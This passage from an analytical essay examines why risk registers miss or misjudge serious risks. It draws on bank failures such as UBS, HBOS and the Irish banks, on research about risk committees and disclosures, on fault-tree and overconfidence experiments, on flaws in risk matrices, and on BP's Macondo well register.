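In the third quarter of 2006, some competitors began creating fewer of these securities and reducing their exposure to US housing. UBS managers saw signs of trouble in the housing market at about the same time, but they thought their own strategy carried little risk. In May 2007 they still expected the business to grow considerably.

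UBS's competitors also generally charged their traders more to borrow from the bank. UBS could borrow cheaply because of its good credit rating, and it passed those low rates on to its traders, whatever they did with the money. Suppose super senior CDOs pay 5.5% interest and a trader can borrow from the bank at 5.3%. Holding $50 billion of them earns $100 million a year. If the bank instead charges 5.6% for money tied up in investments that may be hard to sell, the same holding loses $50 million a year, and the trader has no reason to keep it.

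A higher internal price can therefore limit a risk that nobody has listed. If the bank charges its traders for the possibility that they can't sell, it does not have to predict a housing crash.

These contrasts are only suggestive, because the Commission did not name the more careful banks or show that they lost less because of these two practices. It thought almost everyone in the market had misjudged these mortgages, and noted that Citigroup and Merrill Lynch had also kept super senior CDOs on their books.

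### Irish banks and the property crash

Allied Irish Banks (AIB) is a clearer case of a bank that knew where its risks were. In a statement published by the Oireachtas Banking Inquiry (2015), its former chief credit officer, Kieran Bennett, said that regular reports to the board included an extensive section on property and construction loans, and that staff raised concerns about the concentration when presenting them. AIB still did not reduce its appetite for property, and by late 2007 and 2008 it could no longer do so because the market had dried up.

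Bennett had an obvious interest in showing that his department had given warning. According to The Irish Times' *Banking inquiry*, he also claimed that when he objected in 2007 that the bank's risk controls were too weak, the answer was to "suck it up".

Others at AIB described a more innocent mistake. Donal Forde, who ran its main Irish business, told the inquiry that he had expected the property market to weaken, but not by as much as it did. Another AIB witness told the Oireachtas (2015) that there had been rational grounds for confidence. Banks' risk models and new international capital rules were reassuring, and in mid-2007 an independent economist had presented the board with figures suggesting that Ireland needed more housing.

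All three could be right. The reports accurately showed how much AIB had lent to property, so the bank had listed the concentration but not acted on it. But directors who expected a mild downturn had little reason to act, so they had also misjudged the risk. Outsiders often can't tell whether someone ignored a warning or disagreed with it.

In April 2007, two senior credit managers at Ulster Bank listed job losses in construction among the key risks, along with a worst-case fall in house prices of about 20%, according to The Irish Times' *Ulster Bank predicted fall of 20% in house prices before crash*. Irish house prices eventually fell by about half.

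Ulster Bank had listed the right event and roughly the right mechanism but misjudged the size. That error matters because a bank's potential loss can grow faster than the fall in house prices. If a bank lends €90,000 against a €100,000 house and the price falls by 20%, the house is worth €10,000 less than the loan. If the price halves, the gap is €40,000, so a fall two and a half times as large makes the potential loss four times as large.

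This seems to have been the most common mistake in Ireland. Peter Nyberg, a former International Monetary Fund official who investigated the crisis, found it almost unbelievable that intelligent bankers appeared "not to have been aware of the size of the risks they were taking" (The Irish Times, *AIB failed to pay 'close attention' to big loans*).

### What bankers worried about in 2006

The Centre for the Study of Financial Innovation (CSFI), a London think tank, runs a regular survey, Banking Banana Skins, in which bankers, regulators and other observers rate the risks facing the banking industry. It shows which risks many of the people who wrote and read banks' risk registers considered important, although it isn't itself a bank's register.

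CSFI's *Banking Banana Skins 2008* (2008) gives the rankings for 2006 and 2008 side by side. The later survey had 376 responses from 38 countries. Here are some of the 30 risks:

| Risk | Rank in 2006 | Rank in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity | Not on the list | 1 |
| Credit risk (borrowers failing to repay) | 2 | 2 |
| Credit spreads | Not on the list | 3 |
| Derivatives | 3 | 4 |
| The wider economy | 14 | 5 |
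| Risk management techniques | 10 | 6 |
| Too much regulation | 1 | 8 |
| Management incentives | 26 | 17 |
| Too little regulation | 30 | 29 |

Credit spreads are the extra interest that investors demand for lending to riskier borrowers. They widened sharply in the crisis, which reduced the value of many securities that banks held.

In 2006, survey respondents ranked excessive regulation as the top risk and insufficient regulation as the lowest. The survey had no separate entry for liquidity, although the issue had appeared in HBOS's board minutes the year before. Liquidity problems later did great damage to the bank.

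John Hitchins, who led the UK banking practice of the survey's sponsor, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), wrote that "maybe the last survey did get it right after all". He had gone back to respondents' written comments from 2006 and found three themes that later proved important. Some respondents had feared that defaults by borrowers could cause a shortage of liquidity, some had complained that nobody knew where risks were ending up, and others thought that risk management had become too mechanical.

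He had a point. A panel from CSFI and PwC chose the risks that people could rate, so liquidity's absence from the list does not show that respondents had never thought about it. The first of his themes describes defaults leading to a shortage of funds. The ranking also had some merit, since six of the top ten risks in 2008, including credit risk and derivatives, had been in the top ten in 2006.

But Hitchins picked his three themes after the crisis had begun, and he did not count the themes that did not materialize. A bank could not have done much with the comments in 2006, because nothing marked those three themes as more important than the rest. The 2006 survey's ranked list of risks did not include liquidity.

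The 2008 ranking was much better, but people answered that survey in February and March, when markets had already been in trouble for months. Concern about rogue traders also rose from 27th place to 14th, soon after the French bank Société Générale disclosed a huge loss caused by one of its traders. HBOS did not need rescuing for another six months or so, but by the time of the survey it was too late to respond cheaply.

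### What was missing from each list

The next table classifies the main cases and suggests what would have made each list more useful.

| Case | Classification | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| HBOS: wholesale funding | Listed but misjudged | How long the bank could survive if investors stopped lending |
| HBOS: property loans across divisions | Not listed as one risk | A total for the whole group |
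| HBOS: rapid growth abroad | Listed and not acted on | A limit on growth until controls caught up |
| UBS: super senior CDOs | Not listed in key reports, because misjudged | The full amount held, before hedging |
| AIB: property concentration | Listed and not acted on | Someone with the power to stop the lending |
| Ulster Bank: house prices | Listed but misjudged | A much worse worst case |
| 2006 survey: liquidity | Not listed | An entry that respondents could rank |

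In most of these cases, adding a single figure would have improved the list more than adding entries. UBS could have calculated its figure from its own records, and HBOS could have estimated how long it would last without new wholesale funding. Ulster Bank's figure would have been harder to produce, because the bank would have had to imagine a fall in prices far larger than most forecasters expected.

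The classification probably overstates how well the banks anticipated their failures, because an inquiry searches years of documents after a failure for any sign that somebody saw it coming. At HBOS, the main monthly report to directors was about 100 pages long, or some 1,200 pages a year from that source alone, and a search that large will turn up a mention of almost any risk. Staff highlighted important messages in red, but often highlighted so much that these no longer stood out. Risk was not a standing agenda item, and board meetings usually covered nine to 16 items in two to three hours, which left roughly 8 to 20 minutes for each.

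## Does identifying a risk reduce the loss?

Listing a risk reduces the loss only if someone with authority sees it and changes a decision in a way that lowers the amount the company could lose.

Suppose a company keeps £10 million of stock on the ground floor of a riverside warehouse. An engineer adds "flood ruins the stock" to the register. A director reads the entry and decides to move most of the stock upstairs, and the staff move it. When the river floods, the company loses £2 million instead of £10 million.

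If each of the four steps has an independent 80% chance of happening, the chance that all four happen is only 41%. A better list also helps little if a later step usually fails. If the chance that the director changes anything is only 10%, the chance of all four steps falls to about 5%, and identifying every risk would raise it only to 6.4%.

Banks have failed at different steps between identifying a risk and reducing the loss. UBS left its $50 billion of CDOs out of key reports, so senior managers did not see the danger. HBOS listed the risk of growing too fast abroad but did not act on it. When Silicon Valley Bank breached its interest-rate limit, it responded by changing the assumptions in its model and kept the bonds.

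These cases can't show how often the chain works, because inquiries rarely study a bank where nothing went wrong. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy, although it had a board risk committee and a chief risk officer. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) suggested that, judging by this case, they don't. Answering the question requires comparing many banks, because a well-run bank can have a terrible year and JPMorgan might have lost more without the committee and the officer.

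### Banks with stronger risk functions

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, made such a comparison for 72 large US banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets. They scored each group every year on the strength of its risk function, meaning the staff and directors who oversee risk.

The score combined six facts. Four were about the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was a senior executive, whether the officer was one of the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

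They compared the scores with tail risk, which is the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 13 days). From 1995 to 2010, this fall averaged 4.7%.

Banks that scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis had about 11% less tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns. Over the longer period, the same difference in score was associated with 5% to 13% less tail risk, depending on the method. At the top of that range, shares would fall by about 4.1% on a very bad day instead of 4.7%, a worthwhile but modest improvement.

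If strong risk functions helped because someone spotted the danger in US housing, banks with them should have held fewer of the riskier mortgage securities, those without government backing. They held fewer in the initial analysis, but the largest banks held disproportionately many of these securities, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for that. Banks with stronger risk functions did better in the crisis, but there is no clear evidence that they did so by avoiding the investments that started it.

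Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied whom the chief risk officer reported to. Their initial sample was 372 US banks, and they measured share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. Neither having a chief risk officer on the executive board nor a risk committee made a detectable difference to those returns.

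They also had details of reporting lines for 85 mostly larger banks, whose shares lost 26% on average. After statistical controls, banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had returns about 24 percentage points higher than other banks. Returns were about 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive. The researchers suggest that a chief executive who wants growth may give the officer's warnings too little attention.

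This is plausible, but only seven of the 85 banks had a chief risk officer who reported directly to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. If one of those seven banks had returned 70 points less, their average would have dropped by 10 points.

The results for risk committees at the same 85 banks suggest that some committees were mostly for show. Having a committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower, but each meeting it held per year was associated with returns about 5 points higher. By these estimates, a committee had to meet seven times a year before its bank did better than one without a committee, and the average committee met about four times. Only about 20 of the banks had a committee, so the seven-meeting threshold is unreliable.

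Both studies are about whether a warning was likely to reach someone who could act on it. Neither measured the quality of a risk list. A bank could have a well-paid chief risk officer who reported to the board and a committee that met every month, yet still have a register that omitted its largest exposure.

### Were these banks simply more cautious?

A cautious bank may both build a strong risk function and take less risk. The two would then be correlated even if the risk function had no effect.

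Suppose 50 cautious banks each lose $2 billion in a crisis and 50 bold ones each lose $6 billion. Forty of the cautious banks have strong risk functions, but only ten of the bold ones do. The banks with strong risk functions lose $2.8 billion on average, and the others lose $5.2 billion. A researcher who couldn't observe caution might conclude that a strong risk function nearly halves the loss, even though it has no effect in this example.

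There is good evidence that banks differ in this lasting way. After Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998, markets fell sharply around the world and a group of banks had to rescue a large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management. *This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2011) examined 347 US financial companies that existed both then and in 2006. For every percentage point a company's shares lost in the 1998 crisis, they lost about 0.66 points a year from July 2007 to December 2008.

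Companies with lower returns in 1998 were also more likely to fail. A return one standard deviation lower was associated with a failure rate about 5 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 7.5%. The link between 1998 returns and later share returns came mainly from the worst-hit fifth of companies and from larger banks. That link was about as strong whether or not the chief executive had changed, so the chief executive's appetite for risk does not explain it. Companies that did badly in both crises tended to have grown faster and to rely more on short-term borrowing.

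These results also suggest that identifying a risk may not be enough to reduce the loss. A bank that had just lost a large part of its market value in 1998 knew more about the danger of a market panic than it could have learned from any register. Some people acted on that experience, including a Goldman Sachs executive who got permission in 2004 to borrow for longer periods. But the chief executive of Lehman Brothers said in 2008, "We learned a ton in '98", and Lehman collapsed that September.

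The banks that did not change may have understood the risk and accepted it. Fahlenbrach and his co-authors point out that a business that does badly in a rare crisis can still be the most profitable choice for shareholders. A register can't change such a decision unless it contains information the managers had not taken into account.

Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule out caution as the explanation for their results. They compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any permanent difference between banks, and higher scores were still linked to lower tail risk. But a bank's managers may become more cautious, and then hire a chief risk officer and sell the bank's riskiest assets in the same year.

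To deal with this, they predicted each bank's later score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. They reasoned that a competitor's hiring should affect a bank's own risk only by encouraging it to hire too. The link held again. However, a 1999 law that let banks into new kinds of business probably affected banks of similar size in similar ways, so their risks may have changed together for that reason. The researchers thought that strong risk functions and changing attitudes to risk both played a part and were hard to separate.

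### When the law required a risk committee

The Dodd-Frank Act, which the US passed in 2010 in response to the crisis, provided a better test. It required banking groups with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Some banks therefore made these changes because of their size, whatever their attitude to risk.

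Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, in *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, compared banks just above the size limit with banks just below it, which should otherwise be much alike. They also compared how risk changed at banks that had to create a committee with how it changed at banks that already had one. Overall, they found no evidence that either the committee or the officer reduced risk.

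*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, notes that risk fell after the law passed, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the new committees look effective. According to a summary by Drexel LeBow, the business school where Daniel works, banks also paid more attention to risk in these years, but the required committees and officers were not the reason.

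The evidence on chief risk officers is weaker because Balasubramanyan and colleagues had too few banks near the $50 billion threshold to compare those just above it with those just below. The result for committees applies best to banks with about $10 billion of assets, and less well to the giant banks whose failure would do the most damage.

In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) also found that risk did not fall at banks that created a committee because the law required it. Banks that had already chosen to have one had less tail risk, although their shares were more volatile overall. Among these banks, those whose committees had more risk expertise had fewer bad assets and earned better returns for the risk they took.

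One explanation is that many banks without a committee did not need one. A bank that mainly lends to households and small firms can track its risks through its ordinary accounts, which the audit committee already checks, but a bank that trades complicated derivatives needs directors with the time and knowledge to question its risk figures. Better oversight may also persuade a board that it can safely take more risk, so an unchanged level of risk does not prove that a committee is useless.

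The researchers also interviewed the chairs of 14 risk committees. The chairs said they questioned managers and dealt directly with senior risk staff. This suggests that they did more than approve what managers presented, although few chairs would be likely to say otherwise. They also said that tasks required by regulators took up much of their time, which left less for questioning managers.

### Does publishing a risk change what happens?

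The research on banks is about people and committees. Two studies of companies' public filings come closer to testing the effect of listing risks.

Richter (2023), in *Early disclosure of risks can reduce decline in stocks*, summarises a study by Shiu-Yik Au, Bin Qiu and Jennifer Wu. They used nearly 35,000 annual company observations from 1996 to 2013, a period that includes the SEC's decision to make risk sections compulsory. They found that disclosing risks early made a large fall in a company's share price less likely. The reduction was greatest at companies that had good governance, were hard for outsiders to understand, or were vulnerable to shareholder lawsuits.

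A smaller chance of a crash does not necessarily mean a smaller loss. Suppose a company has five pieces of bad news, each of which will cut its value by 6%. If it discloses one every three months, its shares fall by 6% five times. If it hides all five until it no longer can, they fall by about 27% at once. Only the second case is a crash, but an investor who holds the shares throughout loses the same amount in both. Early disclosure is still valuable because it protects people who would otherwise have overpaid for the shares, and it may give managers a reason to deal with problems sooner.

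Chiu, Kim and Wang (2018), in *Customers' Risk Factor Disclosures and Suppliers' Investment Efficiency*, studied whether a company's risk disclosures affect its suppliers' investment decisions. A supplier often has to build a production line before it knows how much its main customer will buy. The customer has a reason to exaggerate its demand, since the supplier pays for any unused capacity. A supplier may also build too little because it fears the customer will demand a lower price once the line is running. The supplier can check the customer's private promises against its public list of risks.

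The study covered 1,829 annual observations from 2005 to 2011 of US suppliers with at least one customer that accounted for more than 10% of their sales. When the customers' risk sections were longer, or used more words about risk or the future, the suppliers were less likely to invest too much or too little. The link was stronger for suppliers with little bargaining power and for makers of durable goods.

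It was also stronger for suppliers that had listed uncertain demand as a risk in their own filings. This may mean that suppliers that had identified the risk made better use of their customers' warnings. But suppliers that depend heavily on demand would probably list the risk and watch their customers closely even if listing it had no effect.

Motorola's 2007 annual report warned that its plan to separate its mobile phone business could harm relations with suppliers. One supplier, Forward Industries, listed the plan as a risk in its own report the next year. The entry shows that Forward had noticed the danger, but it doesn't show whether the company invested any differently.

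Counting words also doesn't measure whether the warnings were accurate. A customer's risk section may be long because the customer is risky, and although the researchers adjusted for customer risk, they could not rule out every other difference between customers. Still, this is some of the best evidence that a published list can improve a decision, in this case one that the list's authors had no part in.

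### Records for auditors or tools for managers?

In *The Risk Management of Nothing* (2009), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued that organisations had built formal risk management around what auditors and regulators could check. Auditors and regulators can easily check that every entry in a register has an owner, a rating and a recent review date, but they will find it much harder to check whether anyone has thought seriously about how the organisation could collapse. Staff who know this will naturally spend their time on the owners, ratings and dates.

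Power had also warned, in his 2004 pamphlet *The Risk Management of Everything*, that people increasingly manage the risk of being blamed. Employees who worry about blame have a reason to list every danger, because they can point to the entry if one causes a loss. Companies list so many risks in their filings for much the same reason.

Power bases his case on an analysis of how institutions behave, and he did not measure how many registers are like this. The bank research is consistent with his case, since required committees had no detectable effect and their chairs complained about the time compliance took. However, the same chairs described doing real work, so a formal process can take up time without becoming empty.

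A record that an auditor can check can also reveal that a planned response is missing. Official risk assessments stated that the UK had a national plan for SARS, and this claim allowed the UK Covid-19 Inquiry to discover that the plan might never have existed. An auditor who had asked to see the plan in 2015 could have discovered the same thing while there was still time to write it. Auditors may therefore be able to solve Power's problem by checking whether the organisation has carried out the response in each entry, instead of whether someone has filled in every box.

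Robert Kaplan and Anette Mikes, then at Harvard Business School, argued in a 2012 article, *Managing Risks*, that the right method depends on the kind of risk. Some risks, such as fraud or a skipped safety check, arise inside a company and bring it no benefit. Lists and rules suit these preventable risks because the company wants as few such events as possible and usually knows how to stop them. NIST's example of a lost workstation is a preventable risk. Nobody benefits from leaving the workstation unencrypted, so the risk owner only has to get it encrypted.

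A company takes other risks deliberately, because it expects to profit from them. A bank can't forbid losses on loans without giving up lending. For these strategy risks, Kaplan and Mikes recommended discussions in which somebody has the job of challenging the managers. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds spacecraft for NASA, a board of independent experts questions engineers about their designs. For external risks such as natural disasters, which a company can't prevent, Kaplan and Mikes recommended imagining particular scenarios and testing how the company would cope.

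Robert Kaplan and Anette Mikes still wanted companies to list the harder kinds of risk. One of their examples was Volkswagen's Brazilian subsidiary, which used cards to record what could prevent it from meeting each of its strategic goals. A list like this can be useful if managers actually debate what is on it.

This division helps explain why registers can work well for laptops and badly for a bank's main business. An owner can encrypt a laptop without asking anyone to give up a bonus or a growth target, but reducing HBOS's lending would have required the people who ran the bank to change their goals.

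Sorting risks this way takes judgement, and managers can get it wrong. Silicon Valley Bank could not stop interest rates from rising, so a rise looks like an external risk. But the bank chose to buy a large number of long-term bonds, which makes the potential loss a strategy risk. A manager who classes it as external will probably plan how to cope with the loss, even though the bank could avoid much of it by buying fewer bonds.

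## Why do lists leave out or misjudge serious risks?

Legal incentives explain some of the vagueness in public filings, but internal registers have serious gaps too. Some of these gaps come from how people judge risks, and others come from the format, which gives each risk its own row and score.

### People rarely notice what is missing

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment on whether people notice gaps in a list of causes. They used a fault tree, a diagram that starts with a failure and branches into its possible causes. Engineers draw fault trees for nuclear reactors, but this one was about a car that won't start. It had six main branches and a seventh for "all other problems".

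In an experiment described in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), college students imagined 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because the car would not start. They were shown a tree diagram whose branches were categories of causes, and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused. One group saw the full tree, which had six branches. Two smaller groups saw trees from which the researchers had cut three branches. The researchers warned everyone that the named categories probably did not cover all the possibilities.

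A student who noticed the cuts should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems". The table gives the average answers as percentages of all delays.

| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | First cut tree (29 students) | Second cut tree (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
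| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| *What "all other" should have been* | – | *46.8* | *61.1* |

Students who saw the full tree attributed 39 of every 100 delays to the branches missing from the first cut tree. Students who saw that cut tree assigned only about 6 of those 39 to "all other problems" and the rest to the causes they could see.

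The researchers repeated the test with car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the first shortened version. The second group attributed 21.5% of the delays to other problems, but the correct figure was 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as ordinary people. That seems slightly harsh, because the mechanics recovered about 41% of what was missing, compared with 16% for the students. But the groups were small, and the mechanics still missed more than half.

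A second study found the same effect, and people who saw a cut tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. If this carries over to companies, a board with an incomplete register will overrate the listed risks and think the company safer than it is.

Psychologists have disagreed about why this happens. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations. The first, availability, is that people don't think of causes they aren't shown. The second, ambiguity, is that people may count a missing cause under one of the remaining branches. For example, a flat battery stops the starter motor from turning, so a student who saw no battery branch could reasonably count it as a fault in the starting system. The third, credibility, is that people may assume whoever drew the diagram included everything important. To separate these explanations, Russo and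 Kolzow varied how credible the cover story was and, in another part of the experiment, observed people thinking up causes for themselves.

Which explanation is correct matters to anyone who keeps a register. Ambiguity would be fairly harmless, because the company would still have counted the risk, though perhaps under the wrong owner. Credibility could well be a bigger problem in a company than in a laboratory, because the board sees a register backed by the authority of the risk department. If the problem is availability, a simple remedy is to ask people to list the dangers themselves before they see the official list.

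### Past losses set the upper limit

People also tend to misjudge the size of the risks they do list. In 1962 the geographer Robert Kates studied people living on flood plains and described them as "prisoners of their experience". They seemed to worry only about losses no larger than those from floods they had recently lived through. British officials made a similar mistake when they used the SARS outbreak as their only model for a new disease.

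Memory also distorts how people rank risks, as when bankers' rankings followed the latest scandal. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues review, people judged homicide about as common a cause of death as stroke, although strokes killed about 11 times as many Americans. The two newspapers the researchers checked had run about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from all diseases. This coverage may have misled readers, or it may have reflected what they already cared about.

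Experts who have to give a range for an uncertain quantity usually make it too narrow. When researchers ask people for a range that is 98% certain to contain the true value, the value should fall outside it 2% of the time. In experiments it falls outside 20% to 50% of the time. In 1976, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of being right, and all seven ranges missed. If the ranges had been sound and the errors unrelated, the chance of that would have been 1 in 128. (The engineers were all judging the same embankment, so their errors probably were related.)

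A typical register makes this worse by recording only a single impact figure. Ulster Bank's worst case was a 20% fall in house prices, which did not show that a 50% fall was possible.

Sometimes a base rate would be a better guide than anyone's imagination. Around 1980, about 1 in 300 new dams failed when their reservoirs were first filled, yet engineers typically did not calculate a probability of failure for a new dam. An engineer who had solved every problem on a particular site might have felt certain that the dam was safe, but engineers had felt equally certain about some of the dams that failed.

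### One row for each risk

Suppose a food company lists two risks, a shutdown at its factory and a shutdown at its main supplier. Each has a 5% chance of happening in a given year and would cost £10 million. As with the property loans in HBOS's two divisions, the danger depends on whether the risks are connected. The shutdowns may be unrelated. But if both sites depend on the same electrical substation, and only its failure could shut either of them down, they will always shut down together.

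| Outcome in a year | Independent risks | Fully dependent risks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither happens | 90.25% | 95% |
| One happens (£10 million) | 9.5% | 0% |
| Both happen (£20 million) | 0.25% | 5% |
| Average yearly loss | £1 million | £1 million |

The two rows on the register have the same likelihoods, impacts and scores in both cases, and the average loss is also the same. But if the company can survive a loss of £15 million and not one of £20 million, it faces ruin about once in 400 years in the first case and once in 20 years in the second.

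Dependence between risks also raises the share of quiet years from just over 90% to 95%. A company whose risks are all linked will therefore have a better record than its rivals most of the time, and its managers may take this as proof that they are careful.

The dependence doesn't have to be complete. If the substation fails in 4% of years and each site has roughly a further 1% chance a year of shutting down for its own reasons, both sites still shut down together in about 4% of years.

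Listing risks separately is especially misleading for backup systems, because their value depends on their not all failing together. The nuclear plant at Browns Ferry, Alabama, had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing when needed, and the failures were independent, all five would fail together only once in 100,000 times. But the builders had not kept the electrical cables for the different safety systems apart, and in 1975 a single fire damaged all five. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. A register with a separate row for each cooling system could have rated all five accurately and still missed the risk that one fire would damage them all.

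Adding up the rows doesn't help if the entries are only rated low, medium or high. According to an international standard quoted by Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one. Staff can instead take one event, such as a regional power cut, and mark every entry in the register that it would set off, so that the board sees more of its effects than any single row shows.

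### Scores that put risks in the wrong order

Many organisations rate their risks with a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against impact. Each cell has a rating or a colour, usually ranging from green for low risks to red for high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, argued that a typical matrix can correctly and clearly rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. The matrix gives many of the other pairs the same rating even when one risk is far larger, and puts some in the wrong order.

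Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, works through Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated under a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both happen often enough to get the highest rating for frequency. An ounce counts as a negligible spill, so the one-ounce leak is rated a medium risk overall, while the ten-pound leak is rated high. But the one-ounce leak loses 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, which is more than five times as much fuel as the leak with the higher rating.

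If the harm is pollution, the matrix's ranking is probably backwards, because the weekly total matters most. But the ranking may be correct if the danger is fire, since ten pounds of fuel at once could easily be worse than an ounce every 12 minutes.

Another of Cox's examples doesn't have this escape. It uses a grid of only four cells, in which a risk is low if its likelihood and impact are both low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. Suppose that both scales run from 0 to 1, that "high" starts at 0.5, and that more serious events are less likely, so that likelihood and impact always add up to 0.75:

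| | Likelihood | Impact | Likelihood × impact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| Risk B | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |

Risk B is more than twice as large as risk A but has the lower rating. Every low risk on this line is larger than every medium risk, because the low risks all have products above 0.125 and the medium risks all have products below it. The matrix therefore ranks every such pair wrongly, whereas tossing a coin would rank half of them correctly on average. The example assumes that bad events are rarer than mild ones, which is realistic because organisations work hardest to prevent the worst events.

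A better grid can avoid the worst errors, but only if its colouring is tightly restricted. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that points with the same likelihood × impact lie on a curve, which the edges of rectangular cells can never follow. Cox therefore set weaker conditions. Every red risk should be larger than every green one, a small change should not turn a risk from green straight to red, and red and green cells should be coloured consistently. On a three-by-three grid, only one colouring meets these conditions. The cell for the highest likelihood and impact is red, all the cells for the lowest likelihood or the lowest impact are green, and the rest are yellow.

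That grid, the most logical three-by-three matrix, always rates an event with the worst possible impact green, its lowest rating, if the event's likelihood is in the bottom third of the scale. This is a strange result for a register meant to draw attention to rare disasters.

Numbers can mislead as much as colours when they only stand for labels. Suppose one risk has a very low likelihood and a very high impact, and another has a low likelihood and a medium impact. If the five levels from very low to very high are numbered 1 to 5, the first risk scores 1 × 5 = 5 and the second scores 2 × 3 = 6. Krisper lists several other ways of numbering the levels, including 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. With those numbers, the first risk scores 1 × 16 = 16 and the second scores 2 × 4 = 8, so the ranking reverses even though the assessments of both risks are the same.

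Talbot (2023), a risk consultant whose page also promotes risk software, defends risk matrices in a reply titled *Yet another article about risk matrices*. Talbot points out that hardly anyone uses a four-cell grid and that Cox himself only recommended caution. Under the international standard for risk management, staff evaluate each risk further after rating it, so the rating alone should not decide spending. Talbot also regards multiplying likelihood by impact as a misuse of the matrix, and thinks no method could handle vague entries such as "sabotage". Combining overlapping entries usually reduces a register of hundreds to 30 to 50, a manageable number for a matrix.

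Most of Talbot's defence of risk matrices is reasonable, and a matrix does quickly get people talking about which risks are worst. His argument that successful organisations use them is weak, because unsuccessful ones do too. The defence is strongest for organisations that don't multiply likelihood by impact, but Talbot concedes that many do. NIST's sample register also ranks its entries by multiplying the two, though it uses estimates rather than matrix cells.

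Vatanpour and colleagues tested how much the problem matters in practice by placing 12 infections that blood transfusions can pass on in a matrix, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The infections fitted Cox's assumption well because the more serious ones were generally much rarer. HIV had the highest severity score and occurred in about one donor in a million, while 90% of donors carried the much milder Epstein-Barr virus.

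The matrix did better than Cox's theory might suggest. Both infections it rated medium had higher calculated risks than all ten it rated low, and the researchers could produce a clear misordering only by inventing data points in a gap where they had no real infections. However, the largest risk in the low category was about a thousand times the smallest, and the matrix showed both in the same green. The researchers concluded that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not to determine them. Because the test was small and relied on the researchers' own judgements of severity, it doesn't show how often matrices go wrong elsewhere.

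### The risk register for the Macondo well

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst out of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and the well leaked for months. BP, which operated the well, had kept a risk register for it.

According to the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, that register was meant to help the team identify what could go wrong with the well and what the consequences would be, but it did not include safety. The team assessed the listed risks only by their effect on time and cost, and the commission's investigators found no sign that anyone used the register once drilling had begun.

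A conscientious team could keep a register and still omit the risk that mattered most, because people who are asked what could delay a well will think of stuck pipes, bad weather and late deliveries. The team had good reason to think about delay, since the rig cost about $533,000 a day to rent and the well was at least 38 days behind schedule.

A register of costs could have included a blowout, because blowouts are very expensive. One disputed decision was whether to fit more centralizers, which hold a steel pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it. John Guide, who led BP's team for the well, argued against adding more, partly because it would take ten hours. That much time cost about $222,000 at the rig's daily rate. If a blowout costs $50 billion, which is less than BP eventually paid, the delay would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of a blowout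 by just 1 in 225,000. Guide also objected that the extra centralizers might catch on the way down, and the investigators accept that waiting carried some risk. But they found no systematic discussion of the advantages and disadvantages.

Adding a "safety" column might not have been enough. BP put safety first on its staff's performance reviews but measured it mainly by injuries and safety meetings. A manager could do very well on those measures by preventing falls and crushed fingers, even while the chance of a blowout rose.

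The timing of the risk assessment was also a problem. BP required fairly thorough risk analysis, including a review by outsiders, while it was planning a well, but left most further analysis to the team's discretion once drilling began. Almost every decision that the investigators thought might have contributed to the blowout came after drilling began, so even a perfect register from the planning stage would have been out of date.

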